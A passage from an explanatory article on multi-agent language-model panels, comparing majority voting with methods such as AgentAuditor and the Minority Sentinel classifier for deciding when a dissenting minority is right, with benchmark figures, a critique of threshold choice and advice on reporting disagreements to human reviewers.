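AgentAuditor can help even where majorities are usually right. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, it kept the majority's answer in 91.7% of cases where the majority was right and chose the minority's answer in 81.8% of cases where the minority was right. This gives a break-even share of 91%, so it is more accurate than majority vote if the majority is right in less than 91% of the cases where either side is right. It also used about 45% fewer tokens than the judge, because it read only parts of the arguments.

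Across the four systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points. The gain on GSM8K was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored over 92% with a majority vote. Much stronger models would have even less room to improve on problems this easy, and Yang and colleagues didn't test any.

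A further test on two sets of factual questions, MuSiQue and TriviaQA, separates the effect of the method from the effect of training. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 29.8% with a majority vote, 30.5% with the ordinary judge, 32.3% with an untrained auditor and 34.2% with a trained one. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59.9%, 58.5%, 60.9% and 63.4%. The untrained auditor beat the ordinary judge on both sets, so comparing the arguments at the points where they diverge seems to help even without training.

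When the agents disagreed on a MuSiQue question, the trained auditor overrode the majority half the time and was right in only 26% of those cases. Per 100 disputed questions, it still corrected about 13 answers and changed only about 6 from right to wrong, because most of its failed reversals replaced one wrong answer with another. With only two possible answers, the same 26% success rate would have greatly reduced accuracy, because every failed reversal would have replaced a right answer.

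### A classifier trained on debate records

*Minority Sentinel*, from June 2026, uses a conventional statistical classifier to decide when to reverse a vote. Its three agents, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each had a different role. They answered separately and then debated for two rounds. Of the 1,754 debates, 686 (39.1%) ended in a two-to-one split, and the minority was right in 175 of these (25.5%). Reversing the vote in only those 175 debates would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

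Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled 511, for a net loss of 19.16 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that read the full debates, corrected 70 and spoiled 94, a net loss of 1.37 points. The trained classifier corrected 39 and spoiled 9, a net gain of 1.71 points. It corrected fewer answers than the judge, but 81% of its reversals were right, compared with 43% of the judge's.

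The classifier combines many small decision trees and uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its position and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, and the other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, made without seeing the correct answer. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the net gain fell only to 1.43 points, and the ten argument features alone gave 1.25. A developer could therefore keep most of the benefit without paying for an extra model.

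The results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Splits | Minority right | Good reversals | Bad reversals | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

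The best result came from school mathematics, where one side can often point to a specific mistake. In CommonsenseQA the minority was right in almost half the splits, but the classifier found only three of those 54 cases. In six of the nine cases where the classifier wrongly overruled the majority, the minority had argued consistently and raised new points, so persistence is weak evidence that a dissenter is right.

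The 1.71-point gain is probably an overestimate. The classifier gives each minority a score between 0 and 1, and the program reverses the vote if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on separate questions, but for each dataset they chose the threshold with the highest net gain on the test questions. A high enough threshold reverses no votes, for a net gain of zero, so choosing the best threshold almost guarantees that no dataset shows a loss. Positive results on all six datasets are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

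With a single threshold for all the datasets, the best net gain was 1.08 points, and the researchers also chose that threshold on the same questions they used to measure the gain. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds gave gains between 1.31 and 2.00 points, but this only shows how much the result varies with the randomness in training, not how the classifier would do on new questions.

The scores are also not reliable probabilities. If they were, reversing every vote with a score above 0.5 would help on average, but a single threshold helped only at 0.61 or higher. A developer has to set the threshold on labelled splits from the panel in use, and 33 splits are too few to do this well. If a wrong reversal does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should reverse the vote only when the minority's true chance of being right exceeds 75%.

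The sample of questions also looks unusual. The majority was right on only 70.8% of the GSM8K problems, whereas a vote among five Qwen2.5-7B agents reached 94.0% in the test described earlier. The published totals also imply that unanimous panels were right only about 74% of the time, no more often than split ones. Either the questions were unusually hard, or the researchers counted the majority as right in some splits where both sides were wrong. Either way, the share of correct minorities may be quite different on ordinary questions or with current models. None of the three agents is a current model, and the study covers only panels of three.

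### Reporting a disagreement that remains

Most splits will give the program no good reason to reverse the vote. In those cases it should return the majority's answer and report the disagreement, because a split is still a sign that the answer may be wrong. On TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues' panels were right on 77.1% of unanimous questions but only 50.7% of disputed ones, even after the trained auditor had chosen the answer.

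A useful report gives the split in the agents' sealed first answers as well as in their final ones, since debate can turn a three-to-two split into a unanimous vote. It also gives the minority's answer, its best reason, and the test that would settle the disagreement. For the failed shop, it might read: "Three agents blame the database. The other two blame an expired certificate and cite a server log that nobody has checked. Looking up the expiry date would settle this." A confidence score of 60% alone would leave out the information the engineer needs to act. The engineer could also renew the certificate at once, since that does little harm even if the majority is right.

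Often the panel needs more evidence rather than a better way to choose among its answers, because none of them is right. When the majority vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. If the minority's reason rests on a checkable fact, the program should look it up before asking for another opinion. If each side has only an argument, a new source or a different kind of model is more likely to help than another round among the same agents.

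If the disagreement survives these steps and a wrong answer would have serious consequences or be hard to undo, a person should decide. If the agents' errors are independent, a person can find most of the panel's errors by reviewing only the close votes. Five agents that are each right 90% of the time split three to two on 8.1% of two-option questions, and those questions contain 95% of the panel's errors. If errors are correlated, this review misses more of them because the agents sometimes all give the same wrong answer, so the person should also review a random sample of unanimous answers.

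The person should see both arguments before learning which answer the program prefers. Yang and colleagues warn that an elaborate audit can look more reliable than a simple vote and lead users to trust the result too much.
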